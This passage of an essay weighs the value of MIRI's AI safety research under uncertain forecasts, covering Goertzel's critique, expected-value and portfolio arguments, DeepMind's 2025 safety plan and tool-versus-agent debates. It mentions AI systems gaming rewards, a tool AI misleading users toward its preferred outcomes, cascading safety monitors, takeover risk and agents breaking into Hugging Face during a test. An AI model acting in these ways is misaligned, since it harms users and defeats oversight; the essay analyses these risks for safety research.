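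Ben Goertzel was an odder critic, because he was trying to build AGI. The institute had helped fund his open-source project, OpenCog, in 2008. He held the title of Director of Research at the institute for a while and was still an adviser when he wrote his essay. People influenced by the institute had filled the comments on his blog, and one told him that going ahead with an AGI without being 100% sure it was safe amounted to "committing the Holocaust".

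Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, answered them. The Scary Idea is that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to bring about an involuntary end to the human race. He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but denied that anyone had shown this to be likely. He had not found a clear argument for the idea in print, so he put one together from four premises he had often heard:

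- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans. Goertzel found this reasonably plausible.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could quickly lose all respect for them. He doubted this, because human values already take many forms and have survived a great deal of change.
- Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely and people will have little hope of stopping it. He thought a hard takeoff possible, but very unlikely until some AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human.
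- A hard takeoff that doesn't start from a provably Friendly design will very probably produce an AGI that doesn't respect people's right to exist. He had no strong sense of the odds and expected experiments to reveal what they depend on.

He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about a physical machine relies on the laws of physics as currently understood, which scientists may revise. It also needs a mathematically precise goal, and "Friendliness" is too vague to turn into one. GOLEM, his own design for an AGI that might be provably safe, needed far too much computing power to be practical.

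He proposed to build early-stage AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and to study their ethics as well as their intelligence. Humanity could then use a tested theory to decide what to do next, and one of the options he listed was to pause. In the meantime, he was more worried about malicious people using early AGIs for destruction. He thought that giving up on AGI would also lead to deaths, because AGI could cure diseases.

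Goertzel makes a good case against near-certainty, but his own plan also depends on a forecast. Learning from artificial toddlers is safe only if the path to a dangerous system is gradual and people can tell when they are getting close. Otherwise, his experiments could be the accident that the institute feared. AI's visible progress so far favours his forecast over Yudkowsky's, but it doesn't show what happens after AI reaches human level.

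Someone can reject the Scary Idea and still see a lot of risk. In a comment on *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, Goertzel predicted that a formal version of the argument would support neither the Scary Idea nor complacency, because its premises were so uncertain. He had named the philosopher Nick Bostrom as someone who didn't accept the idea. Another commenter recalled that Bostrom gave AI a nearly 50% chance of arriving by 2100, and existential catastrophe about a 20% chance if it did. Together, these estimates imply a risk of about 10%, which is far from "highly likely" but would be alarming for almost any other technology.

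Goertzel's position has barely changed. In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Goertzel replied with *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*. He recalled that Yudkowsky had visited his company in 2000 to persuade him to stop, or at least to think hard about safety. In a passage of the reply that Clark (2025) quotes in *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*, Goertzel accepts that nobody can be certain AGI won't cause human extinction, but he still rejects the step from that uncertainty to "everybody dies".

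### The forecast that remains

The goal matters only if some forecast supports it. An example in Goertzel's essay shows why, although he used it to make a point about the limits of proof. Perhaps an alien race is watching us and will swoop down and eat us as soon as we reach an IQ of 333. Nobody can rule this out, and it would be as bad as any AI disaster, but nobody spends money on defending against it because there is no reason to expect it. The important question is how strong the forecast must be to justify the goal.

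The case for Friendly AI research seems to require that AI will be able to do serious harm, that it may not do what people intend by default, and that work done beforehand can change this. This minimal forecast sets no date for AI and doesn't depend on who builds it, how they build it or how fast it improves.

In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, the philosopher Richard Chappell argues that superintelligence is only a matter of time and that we should allow at least a 1% chance of it within five years. He says we can't be confident that humanity would long survive it, and that even slower progress could gradually take power away from people. He concludes that the risk warrants urgent investigation and precautions, but deliberately leaves open what form they should take.

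One critic replied that any given decade has far less than a 1% chance of producing superintelligence, since there are so many decades in which it could happen. Chappell answered that it is much more likely in a decade when AI is already making surprising progress and some experts expect more. Another participant started from a 25% chance of AGI within a century, which is 2.5% per decade if spread evenly. Even after dividing that by five for the coming decade, the remaining 0.5% seemed to them worth worrying about.

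Another critic said that such small probabilities are unfalsifiable, because if a decade passes without AGI, people who gave it 0.002%, 2% or even 60% can all believe they were right. But under the scoring method Christiano used for his bet, a decade without AGI would favor 2% over 60% by a factor of 0.98 / 0.40, or about 2.5. It would favor 0.002% over 2% by a factor of only 1.02, so the critic is right about the small probabilities that matter here.

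Other kinds of evidence could still refute each part of the minimal forecast. The claim that AI will be able to do serious harm would be false if AI stopped improving well short of human ability, or if great intelligence gave little power over the physical world. A commenter in 2010 suspected the latter, and guessed that an AGI with 100 times human speed and memory would accelerate technology much less than people on the forum expected. A long plateau in AI progress would support the sceptics, but the length of tasks that AI can complete has shown no sign of one. The claim about harm could also be true only because of malicious users, whom Goertzel worried about. Research on giving an AI the right goals would then do little good, since the AI would be doing what its user wanted.

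The claim that AI may not do what people intend would become hard to defend if developers kept making systems more capable without taking special care over their goals, and the systems still behaved as intended in unfamiliar situations with nobody checking. Defenders could fairly reply that a stronger system might behave differently, but if they said this after every good result, no evidence could count against the claim. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, saying that it doesn't provide the evidence its title calls for. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run an AI company and have an interest in the answer. Their complaint is much stronger against "everyone dies" than against "may not do what people intend", because a few well-documented cases of capable systems pursuing something else would be enough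 to support "may".

Forecasting errors most threaten the claim that early work can help. That claim would be false if the results never applied to the systems people build, or if developers would have fixed the same problems anyway. Goertzel's argument against provable safety, if correct, rules out one kind of preparation but not his own experiments. A wrong guess about the technical route makes early results less likely to apply, so it can make a particular piece of research useless even if the goal still matters.

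*Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* criticizes the institute's case as "strongly conjunctive", meaning that many specific speculations must all be true. Each additional requirement makes the whole case less probable. This is a good objection to the six-step case. The minimal forecast is less vulnerable because it has fewer requirements, and AI could become dangerous or go wrong in several different ways.

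A more general argument also supports fewer specific conclusions. Karnofsky had complained in 2010 that most arguments for focusing on existential risk sounded "non-contingent", as if they would be equally good whatever the facts about the world, the proposals or the people involved. Part of this complaint doesn't apply to the minimal forecast, since evidence could refute it. But the forecast doesn't help anyone choose which organisation to fund or which method to use. Someone who falls back on it to defend MIRI's research has argued only that some research is worth doing, and still has to argue for MIRI's.

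### Would asteroid defence be a better use of money?

Another critic on LessWrong in 2010 agreed that friendly intelligent machines would be a great asset but thought the money should go elsewhere. The critic thought funding Friendly AI research was so unlikely to make a real difference to whether people developed safe machines that asteroid defence would probably reduce existential risk more. An opponent replied that asteroid strikes are very rare, so the research would not have to achieve much to do better than asteroid defence. But a donor can still do more good by removing most of a small risk than by funding work that leaves a larger one unchanged. The critic supposed that an asteroid defence programme might cost no more than a few hundred million dollars, and another participant thought that people could adapt existing military technology for it.

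The opponents had two better replies. They first argued that so few people worked on AI risk that an extra person or dollar would count for more. The critic answered that a problem may get little attention because people know that nothing can be done about it. The opponents also asked how anybody would know when the time had come to work on the problem if no small team was studying it. The critic didn't really answer this, but accepted that such research was productive and said that the dispute was only about where additional money would do the most good. This is a significant concession because it allows for a small research group while leaving open whether the Singularity Institute deserved a larger budget.

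The dispute also concerned the institute's conduct. The same critic wanted a more transparent and accountable organisation. *Other Existential Risks* (2010) also criticised the institute, but in February 2014 its author added a note saying that the organisation had changed substantially and the criticisms no longer applied.

The comparison with asteroids has also changed, because funding for asteroid tracking grew more than tenfold between 2010 and 2016, so an extra dollar there probably buys less than it did. The first critic in Chappell's discussion argues that AI risk is no longer neglected either, because companies, universities and some governments now take it seriously. The critic also calls the research futile, because nobody can study a technology that doesn't exist. That objection was powerful in 2010, when researchers had no general-purpose AI systems to test. Now that they do,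 it holds only if AGI will need something entirely different, as the critic believes. The objection therefore depends on a forecast about the technical route to AGI, which is the kind of forecast that MIRI got wrong.

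## How much is the research worth when the forecasts are uncertain?

A donor who can't tell which forecast is right can still compare research projects. One way is to list the ways AI might develop, estimate how much good a project would do in each, and weight those estimates by how likely the scenarios are:

V(*project*) = Σ P(*s*) × D(*s*)

The expected value of a research project is the sum of P(*s*) × D(*s*) over all scenarios, where P(*s*) is the probability of scenario *s* and D(*s*) is the difference the project makes in that scenario compared with nobody doing it. A utility maximiser uses the same sum to choose an action. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) applies it to early and late dates for advanced AI, and calls D(*s*) "leverage".

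The numbers in this example are only an illustration. The specialised project assumes that people will design AI by hand and that it will then improve very fast, roughly as MIRI expected. The general project assumes much less about how AI works.

| Scenario | Specialised project | General project |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed AI with a fast takeoff | 10 | 4 |
| Trained networks that improve gradually | 1 | 5 |
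| No powerful AI this century | 0 | 1 |

Before deep learning took off, a funder might have given these scenarios probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

- Specialised: 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 6.3
- General: 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.0

After watching deep learning succeed, the same funder might switch to 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2:

- Specialised: 0.1 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.7
- General: 0.1 × 4 + 0.7 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.1

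The change reduces the specialised project's value by almost three quarters and leaves the general project's value unchanged. But the specialised project still scores 1.7, and more than half of that comes from a scenario that now looks unlikely. If the chance of no powerful AI stays at 0.2, the specialised project scores higher than the general project whenever hand-designed AI with a fast takeoff has a probability above 0.34, so its supporters don't have to show that this scenario is more likely than not.

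Yudkowsky's forecasting record is mainly evidence about the probabilities. The 10 in the table is also a forecast, and a sceptic could accept MIRI's whole picture of how AI would arrive but doubt that MIRI's mathematics would help. An entry could also be negative if a project would make things worse. Daniel Dewey, a grant-maker, later gave his own probabilities for MIRI's work.

### Spreading the bets

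Taken literally, the formula implies that all the money should go to the project with the highest score, which is right only if the last dollar does as much good as the first. Suppose the first million dollars spent on the general project adds 4.1 and each further million adds half as much as the one before. The second million adds 2.05 and the third about 1.0, so the third million would do more good on the specialised project, where the first million adds 1.7.

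This is one way to justify a portfolio approach, which means funding several lines of research that rest on different assumptions. Victoria Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, recommended it because AI safety researchers have to prepare for systems whose design nobody knows yet. Some of the work will turn out to be useless, but a varied field is more likely to contain somebody who was right. She described several assumptions on which research groups differ:

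- **How similar future AI will be to present AI.** If future systems also learn by trial and error from a reward signal, we should expect them to find even cleverer ways to game the reward. Experiments on current systems are then a good investment. Without that assumption there is more reason to work from first principles. Krakovna's impression was that safety researchers in industry assumed more similarity than those at MIRI.
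- **Whether to define a goal or have the AI learn it.** One group tried to define an AI's impact on the world by breaking the world down into about 20 billion variables. Another used human feedback to teach a system tasks that are hard to specify, such as a backflip.
- **How abstractly to state the goal.** Designers could specify "breathable air" directly and leave vaguer ideas such as "harm" to a more abstract method. Air pollution would then count as a failure under both, which gives some protection if one of them is wrong.
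- **Whether the AI is one agent or many parts.** MIRI studied a single unified agent. A system of separately trained parts might be safer, because designers can limit what each part does and use some parts to check others.

Krakovna considered a line of research worthwhile if it helped to cover the space of reasonable assumptions. She thought MIRI's controversial research was quite useful by this standard, because no other group was exploring the same combination of assumptions.

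This is a good argument for giving MIRI some money, but it isn't much help in deciding the amount. Other researchers may be ignoring an assumption because they find it implausible, and Krakovna doesn't say how probable an assumption has to be to count as reasonable. Ngo suggests a way to set the amount, which is to fund each outlook in proportion to how much one trusts it. By that rule, MIRI's share should have shrunk as deep learning advanced.

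G Gordon Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, instead proposed that researchers should prefer missing good research programmes to pursuing ones that will unexpectedly fail, and should rely on as few assumptions as possible. He expects AGI to end in either great success or catastrophe, with little in between. Rejecting a scheme that would have worked delays the benefits, while trusting one that fails leads to astronomical loss. Probability supports his preference for fewer assumptions, since five independent assumptions, each 80% likely, have a 33% chance of all holding, compared with 51% for three.

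His main example is how an AI should settle conflicts between people's values. An AI built to assume that moral facts exist might adopt a false moral belief and override what people want, while one built to assume that there are none might miss any that do exist. He recommends an AI that stays undecided, because it can correct itself in either case.

Worley treats pursuing a research programme and trusting its result as the same mistake. A programme that fails while it is still research wastes some salaries and a few years. Catastrophe comes when someone switches on a powerful AI, wrongly believing that the scheme works. His rule is sensible for someone deciding whether to switch on an AI, but a funder choosing between early research projects does better by funding a range of them.

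### A plan that lists its assumptions

Krakovna is also a core contributor to the safety plan that Google DeepMind published in 2025. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, had to choose between methods that might give strong theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time, and rougher methods that developers could use sooner. To make that choice they wrote down what they expect about AI development and what follows from each expectation:

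- **The current approach continues.** They concentrate on networks that learn through gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which adjusts a network's numbers step by step to reduce its errors.
- **AI can exceed human ability.** People alone will not be able to supervise such a system, so developers will need AI to help with the supervision.
- **Dates are very uncertain, but powerful AI by 2030 is plausible.** Safety measures must therefore be available at short notice.
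- **Progress may accelerate.** AI that automates research could lead to better AI, which then does still more research. There would be little time to react, so AI may have to take on some of the safety work.
- **Progress is roughly continuous.** General ability will not jump by a large amount while computing power and research effort grow gradually. Developers can therefore test their methods as they go, and need to prepare only for the next few increases in scale.

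Shah and colleagues call their approach "anytime" because they want developers to be able to adopt its measures quickly whenever they become necessary. Most of the measures fit into existing methods of training and running AI. In one, two copies of a model look for flaws in each other's answers and point them out to a human judge. In another, a monitor that uses little compute checks everything the model produces and passes anything suspicious to a more capable monitor that uses more. In 2013, Yudkowsky gave almost the opposite advice, because he thought safety had to shape the design from the beginning.

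The continuity assumption allows for some of what MIRI meant by a fast takeoff. AI ability could rise smoothly with research effort while research effort rises very quickly, so that years of progress fit into a few months. But Shah and colleagues rule out a single step from today's chatbots to a system that makes all human labour obsolete. They admit that if that happened, they would very probably have missed some major problem.

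Because the assumptions are listed separately, we can see what would happen if each one were wrong. If powerful AI doesn't arrive until 2060, the anytime measures will still work, although researchers may have neglected slower methods that would have worked better. If AI becomes powerful in a single step, the plan to test and correct the methods along the way will fail when it is most needed.

In the podcast episode *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, host Daniel Filan questioned Albanie, one of the paper's co-authors, about the first assumption. Filan observed that a more specific assumption is harder to believe but justifies more research, the same trade-off as in the table of scenarios. Albanie said this assumption was fairly loose. It would still hold if another design replaced the transformer, the network design behind current language models. It would not hold for AI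 made by copying human brains, and might not for a system of logical rules that didn't depend on learning or search.

Albanie also said that the team would very probably revise the plan within its five-year horizon. Filan suggested a crude estimate of the risk that the current approach will fail. If it has lasted about twelve years, its chance of failing in any one year might be around one in twelve, which gives it about a 65% chance of lasting another five years. There is therefore a real chance that DeepMind will have to replace part of its strategy. Albanie relied more on evidence that computing power and the other inputs could keep growing until 2030.

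DeepMind's plan is therefore also a specialised project, suited to the second scenario in the table, but Shah and colleagues chose it when that scenario was already under way. It leaves out much of what worried Yudkowsky, because it covers AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks and puts off the new risks that superintelligence might bring. DeepMind rejects several of MIRI's assumptions in its main plan, but Shah and colleagues still recommend that the field also invest in slower research that could provide greater safety. One of their examples is agent foundations, the kind of mathematics that MIRI did.

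### When to do the work

A specialist who starts too early may work on the wrong thing. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that we are "nearsighted" about time. He imagined someone who spends a decade working to make self-improving AI safer. She might later find that another risk was greater, that a different part of the AI problem mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that she should have worked on policy. If she had waited, she would have known more about where to put her effort.

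Ord also gave reasons to start some kinds of work early. A change of direction does more good the sooner it comes. Early training is useful for longer, and recruiting people early adds to the work that everyone can do later. Some research has to happen in order, just as builders can't put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth. This last reason best fits Yudkowsky's view that the theory would take a long time, but Ord was least certain of it. His examples from business suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most.

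In a survey of 174 experts at the time, the median date by which they gave even odds of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Among leading AI researchers, it was 2050. With most of the risk 25 to 35 years away, Ord thought specific research might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while building up the field or improving its direction might have ten times the value it would have later. On this view, even correct forecasts about AI would not have justified putting most of the effort into technical work in 2001.

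He did accept that some early technical research was worthwhile for its side effects. It can help people find out whether a risk is real, make the subject respectable to academics and keep a movement going. Muehlhauser had given similar reasons for MIRI's mathematics the year before. If Gwern is right that the later safety organisations would not exist without Yudkowsky, the early work may have been worth far more as recruitment than as mathematics. But its recruitment value can't justify doing the same mathematics forever, because MIRI is no longer needed to show that the subject exists.

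Ord returned to timing in 2026, when many people expected AI much sooner. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he recommends planning for a wide range of dates instead of picking an early or late one. His own median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, known for expecting AI early, spreads his probabilities widely. His forecast implies a 28% chance that such AI arrives during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still. Planning only for the most likely term would therefore ignore a 65% chance that it arrives in another.

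Ord considers a book that would take about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving before then, so even if the book would be useless in that case, it keeps 80% of its value. A quick project would have to be more than 80% as good as the book would be without early AI to beat it. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for early AI.

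The 80% figure assumes that help is equally valuable whenever AI arrives. Suppose instead that help is worth three times as much if AI comes early, because fewer people will be ready. A quick project that helps in either case then scores 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, while an equally good book still scores 0.8. The book would have to be 1.75 times as good as the project to match it, rather than 1.25 times. Ord accepts that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of being late. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he agreed that work aimed at early AI is more concrete, but he still wanted a balanced portfolio.

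In what it calls a rough research note, Forethought tried to estimate how leverage varies with the date AI arrives. It put the value of a future without an AI takeover 30 to 50% higher if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 rather than by 2027, mainly because the earlier scenario carries a greater danger of a few people seizing extreme power. A researcher who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers could achieve this larger cut and should concentrate on early dates, but thinks donors have more leverage if AI comes somewhat later, since new organisations need time to use donations well.

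These estimates are too uncertain to base a career choice on, but they show why a wrong forecast date can both raise and lower the value of research. If AI comes later than expected, researchers have more time to finish, but they are more likely to have worked on the wrong problem, and someone else is more likely to have solved the right one.

### Huge stakes and tiny probabilities

A well-known weakness of the formula is that a large enough benefit can make up for even a tiny probability of success. In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands ten dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people if you refuse. However small a probability you give the threat, the stranger can name enough victims to make refusing look worse than paying.

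Karnofsky often heard a similar argument from supporters of the Singularity Institute, who told him that "even an infinitesimal chance that it is right" would be enough to justify supporting it, given what was at stake. He rejected this argument in 2012, and pointed out that the institute's most prominent representatives, Yudkowsky and its former president Michael Vassar, did too. He said they wanted people to support the institute only if it was a strong organisation with strong arguments. So refuting the argument from tiny probabilities doesn't refute Yudkowsky's case.

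Karnofsky had set out his reasons in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Most people would trust an older restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars more than a new one with three reviews averaging 5, because three reviews are weak evidence. To account for this, the website BeerAdvocate added ten imaginary average reviews, at 3.66 stars, to each beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores about 3.97, and one with a hundred five-star reviews scores about 4.88.

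We can treat an estimate of how much good an action will do in the same way. Before hearing the estimate, you have some idea of how much good similar actions usually do, which statisticians call a prior. Suppose your prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Somebody then estimates the action's value at X, with a standard error of X and so a variance of X², which means the true value could easily be 0 or 2X.

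Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, gives a weighted average of the prior and the estimate, in which each one's weight is 1 divided by its variance:

- The prior has mean 0 and weight 1.
- The estimate has value X and weight 1/X².
- Adjusted value = (1 × 0 + (1/X²) × X) / (1 + 1/X²) = (1/X) / (1 + 1/X²) = X / (1 + X²)

An estimate of 1 shrinks to 0.5, an estimate of 10 to 0.099, and an estimate of 100 to 0.01. Above 1, a larger claim deserves less weight because the error grows with the size of the claim. By this calculation, the mugger doesn't make his claim more persuasive by adding victims.

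Many people try to be cautious by assuming that an estimate of X is 99.99% likely to be worthless, which leaves an expected value of 0.0001 × X. Because this discount is fixed, a large enough estimate always produces a large expected value. When X is 100, the result is 0.01, almost the same as the Bayesian answer. But when X is a million, the result is 100, while the Bayesian answer is one millionth.

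Ord replied under the post on GiveWell's blog. He agreed that people should adjust rough estimates towards a prior, but denied that the right prior in cases like the mugging is normal or log-normal (meaning that the logarithm of the value is normal). He didn't explain why there, but the choice of distribution greatly affects the result. A normal distribution has very thin tails. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, it gives a value above 10 a probability of less than one in 10²², so a person with this prior has almost ruled out an action that valuable before hearing any evidence. A Cauchy distribution, which is also symmetrical, has much heavier tails. If half of its probability lies between −1 and 1, it gives a value above 10 a probability of about 3%.

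Changing either the prior or the error changes the adjusted values a great deal:

| Estimate | Normal prior, error equal to the estimate | Cauchy prior, error equal to the estimate | Normal prior, error fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.89 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 50 |

With the Cauchy prior, the adjusted value levels off just below 1 instead of falling as claims get bigger. With a still heavier tail, it would grow with the claim, and Pascal's mugging would work again. If the error is fixed instead of growing with the estimate, an estimate of 100 is adjusted to 50. GiveWell's result therefore depends on the shape of the prior and on the assumption that errors grow with the estimate, and doesn't follow from Bayes's rule alone.

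A donor judging MIRI in 2012 could reasonably assume growing errors, because nobody had data on how much its research reduced the risk. A thin-tailed prior is harder to defend, because a few actions in history, including the founding of some research fields, have done many thousands of times as much good as an ordinary one. But a donor who allows for such cases should also consider that people rarely identify them in advance.

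Karnofsky didn't think people should always use a formula to work out the adjustment. He trusted his informal objections more than the mathematics. Amodei, who supplied the mathematics, commented that maximising expected value may be the right goal, but that writing out probabilities and payoffs is often a bad way to pursue it. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* similarly recommends being more hesitant to act when the reasoning behind an action is less certain, even after adjusting the probability.

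Better evidence can raise the adjusted value of a large estimate. Karnofsky gave more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. In the formula, a single estimate of 10 with an error of 10 has an adjusted value of 0.099. A hundred such estimates, if independent, have a combined error of 1, which raises the adjusted value to 5. A hundred people repeating the same argument about takeoff would not raise it this way, because they would all share the argument's mistakes.

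The Pascal's mugging argument also doesn't apply when the probability is substantial. People who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% or 10% are making an ordinary claim about risk, like a town that prepares for a flood with those odds. Karnofsky agreed that much of the dispute was about ordinary claims like this. He listed doubts about whether AGI was close, whether it would be as powerful as the institute thought, and whether it would attack people instead of bargaining with them. He wrote that if those had been the only objections, he would have thought the institute's scenario likely enough to deserve investment.

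He refused because he had doubts about the work. He thought there was an over 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant, unimportant or nonsensical. That still leaves up to a 10% chance that the distinction matters, which is not tiny, but he also thought the institute's approach was more likely to increase the risk than reduce it.

The adjustment applies to the estimate of what a grant achieves, so supporters can't answer this objection by pointing to the size of the danger. A small chance of success isn't always a reason to refuse a grant, since a large field can do a lot of good even if each member is unlikely to make the difference. But that reasoning requires evidence that the field as a whole reduces the risk.

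The size of the stakes is also open to question. David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to survive 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4 more centuries. Eliminating this century's risk raises the total to 5. If the risk is 1% per century, eliminating this century's risk raises the total from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, because a higher risk now comes with a higher risk later, which shortens the future that the work was supposed to save.

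Thorstad's argument removes the astronomical estimates of the research's value that made tiny probabilities seem sufficient. The research could still have value, because one more century is worth a great deal to the billions of people who would live in it. To justify the astronomical estimates, supporters have to argue that the danger is temporary and that the risk will fall to a very low level once people get through it. Some expect a well-designed superintelligence to lower the risk by protecting humanity from other threats, but then the largest benefits depend on another forecast about AI.

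## Does the research still apply if AI is built in a different way?

A wrong forecast about the technical route does most damage to highly reliable agent design, MIRI's mathematics of ideal reasoning, which its practitioners now usually call agent foundations. They want a complete theory built from first principles, and they leave until later the question of how much computing power an ideal agent would need. Daniel Dewey led grant-making for technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky also worked. In *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* (2017), he listed four of its topics:

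- **Induction.** How should an agent learn from what it observes, given that it is part of the physical world it is learning about and that other agents may be simulating it?
- **Decision theory.** How should an agent choose when other agents can predict its choice, or when exact copies of it face the same choice? How can it avoid giving others a reason to threaten it?
- **Logical uncertainty.** How confident should an agent be about something that follows from what it already knows but would take too long to work out? Someone who hasn't calculated the trillionth digit of pi can sensibly give 7 a one-in-ten chance. Ordinary probability theory allows only 0 or 1, because the definition of pi already settles the digit.
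- **More capable successors.** How can an agent trust a similar but more powerful agent without simulating it? People do something like this when they expect a chess program to win without knowing which moves it will make.

Induction shows what the researchers find unsatisfactory about existing theories. In Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of learning, the learner considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far. A program *n* bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. Suppose only two programs fit, one of 10 bits and one of 13. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the learner gives it a probability of 8/9 and the longer one 1/9. If they predict different things, the next observation will rule out at least one.

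No real computer can do this for all possible programs, and the theory has another problem. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter used it to define AIXI, an ideal agent that learns in this way and takes the actions it expects to bring the most reward. In every world that AIXI considers, an action goes in and an observation comes out, and nothing can damage the machinery AIXI runs on. Yudkowsky pointed out in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that AIXI may therefore drop an anvil on its own head. Agent foundations researchers want a theory of learning without this flaw.

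Engineers build today's AI by training a network and seeing what it can do, not by starting from a mathematical theory of ideal agents. Such a theory is useful to them only if they can learn something about the network from its conclusions.

### Tools and agents

Karnofsky had doubts about this before deep learning became dominant. On his 2011 call with Tallinn, he said he expected people working with computers to surpass human ability in any field, including the study of intelligence itself, before a computer did so alone. He saw a good chance that new tools for thinking about AGI would make the Singularity Institute's work "moot" before anybody built an AGI. He also argued that AI would naturally develop as tools, because most software makes suggestions to people. A year later, he listed the institute's neglect of tool AI among his main objections. His examples of tool AI included Google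 Maps and IBM's quiz program Watson, which can answer questions on a game show but can just as easily display its best candidate answers with a score for each.

Yudkowsky denied that a switch to tools would waste the institute's work, because a planning tool still needs an accurate model of the world and its designers still have to define what counts as helping the user. Karnofsky had sketched a program that scores every possible action and reports the best. Yudkowsky replied that even Google Maps doesn't check every route, and that a general planner would have far too many options to try. Its suggestions would depend partly on which plans were easiest for it to generate, and people often couldn't check those plans. If the tool recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, its users might be unable to confirm that the protein would fold as predicted.

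He also repeated a reader's example of a tool that goes wrong without taking any action itself. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that he will soon die of it whatever he does, and the patient kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. If a designer instead rewarded the tool for how good the outcome is, it might tell people falsehoods that lead them to what it counts as a good outcome.

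Yudkowsky didn't accept that tools were the default. A car adjusts its fuel mix without asking the driver, and trading programs place orders too quickly for a person to approve each one. He allowed that a tool might turn out to be the best design, and that one that never modified itself would remove some of the problems his team was studying. A system administrator commenting under Karnofsky's post described how tools become agents in ordinary office automation. He writes a program that answers a question and, once it does so reliably, lets it act with as little human input as possible.

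Karnofsky was partly right about how AI models begin. Developers first train a language model to predict text. According to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, purely predictive training should produce a predictor, not an agent, and this has remained true as models have grown much larger. The essay puts the risk that this training alone will create a coherent misaligned model at 1 to 5%, down from an earlier estimate of 5 to 10%.

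But after training models to predict, developers train them to carry out tasks and connect them to computers where they can act, much as the system administrator described. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face, as METR reported the following month. "Tools by default" has failed as a forecast of what companies would deploy.

This removes one reason to think MIRI's mathematics would be moot, but it doesn't show that the mathematics applies to the agents people have built. Karnofsky expected better theories of intelligence to overtake MIRI's, but a method of building AI that needs very little such theory overtook them instead.

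### Could safety come later?

At the 2013 meeting, Amodei and Steinhardt questioned whether a system had to be designed for safety from its lowest level. In MIRI's published transcript, Amodei imagined that within 10 or 20 years Google would build a vision system as good as the human visual cortex. It would work statistically, like a neural network, and nobody would understand in detail how it classified what it saw. He doubted that an AI containing such a module would necessarily be dangerous, because the AI could probably learn the module's limitations.

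Because such a module would only form beliefs, Yudkowsky was "basically happy" to put it into a Friendly AI if people understood its learning algorithm. He was much more nervous about methods that try many policies (rules for choosing actions) in simulation and keep whichever works best, especially if the system used such a policy to modify itself.

Steinhardt asked why statistical testing couldn't provide enough assurance. Yudkowsky accepted that if a thousand independent draws from a barrel all turn out well, the next draw from the same barrel is very unlikely to go wrong. But he argued that a superintelligence would face conditions no test had included and could change its own code, so its behaviour would no longer be a draw from the same barrel. He didn't believe testing could establish even a 90% chance of good behaviour. Muehlhauser compared the task to sending a robot to Mars, where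 engineers test some parts, prove things about others and add spare hardware. Steinhardt replied that Mars is an unusually simple environment and that the same methods wouldn't transfer well to more complicated ones.

Steinhardt also thought that a system that blindly repeated whatever had worked before would work badly. Yudkowsky gave the human brain as a counterexample. Evolution kept what had worked in the past, and brains still function, but they cope poorly with novelties such as high-fructose corn syrup.

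Yudkowsky was comfortable with Amodei's vision system because modelling the world was separate from choosing what to do. In today's agents built on language models, the same network does both. Developers also train these agents with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, so his worry about policies selected for past success applies to them. Amodei and Steinhardt were right that developers would build very capable systems out of parts that nobody fully understood, and would do much of the safety work on such systems. Nobody knows yet whether that work will be enough for superintelligence. Yudkowsky's argument that good behaviour in tests may not continue in new conditions doesn't depend on how the AI works, so it still applies to deep learning.

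### Dewey's 10%

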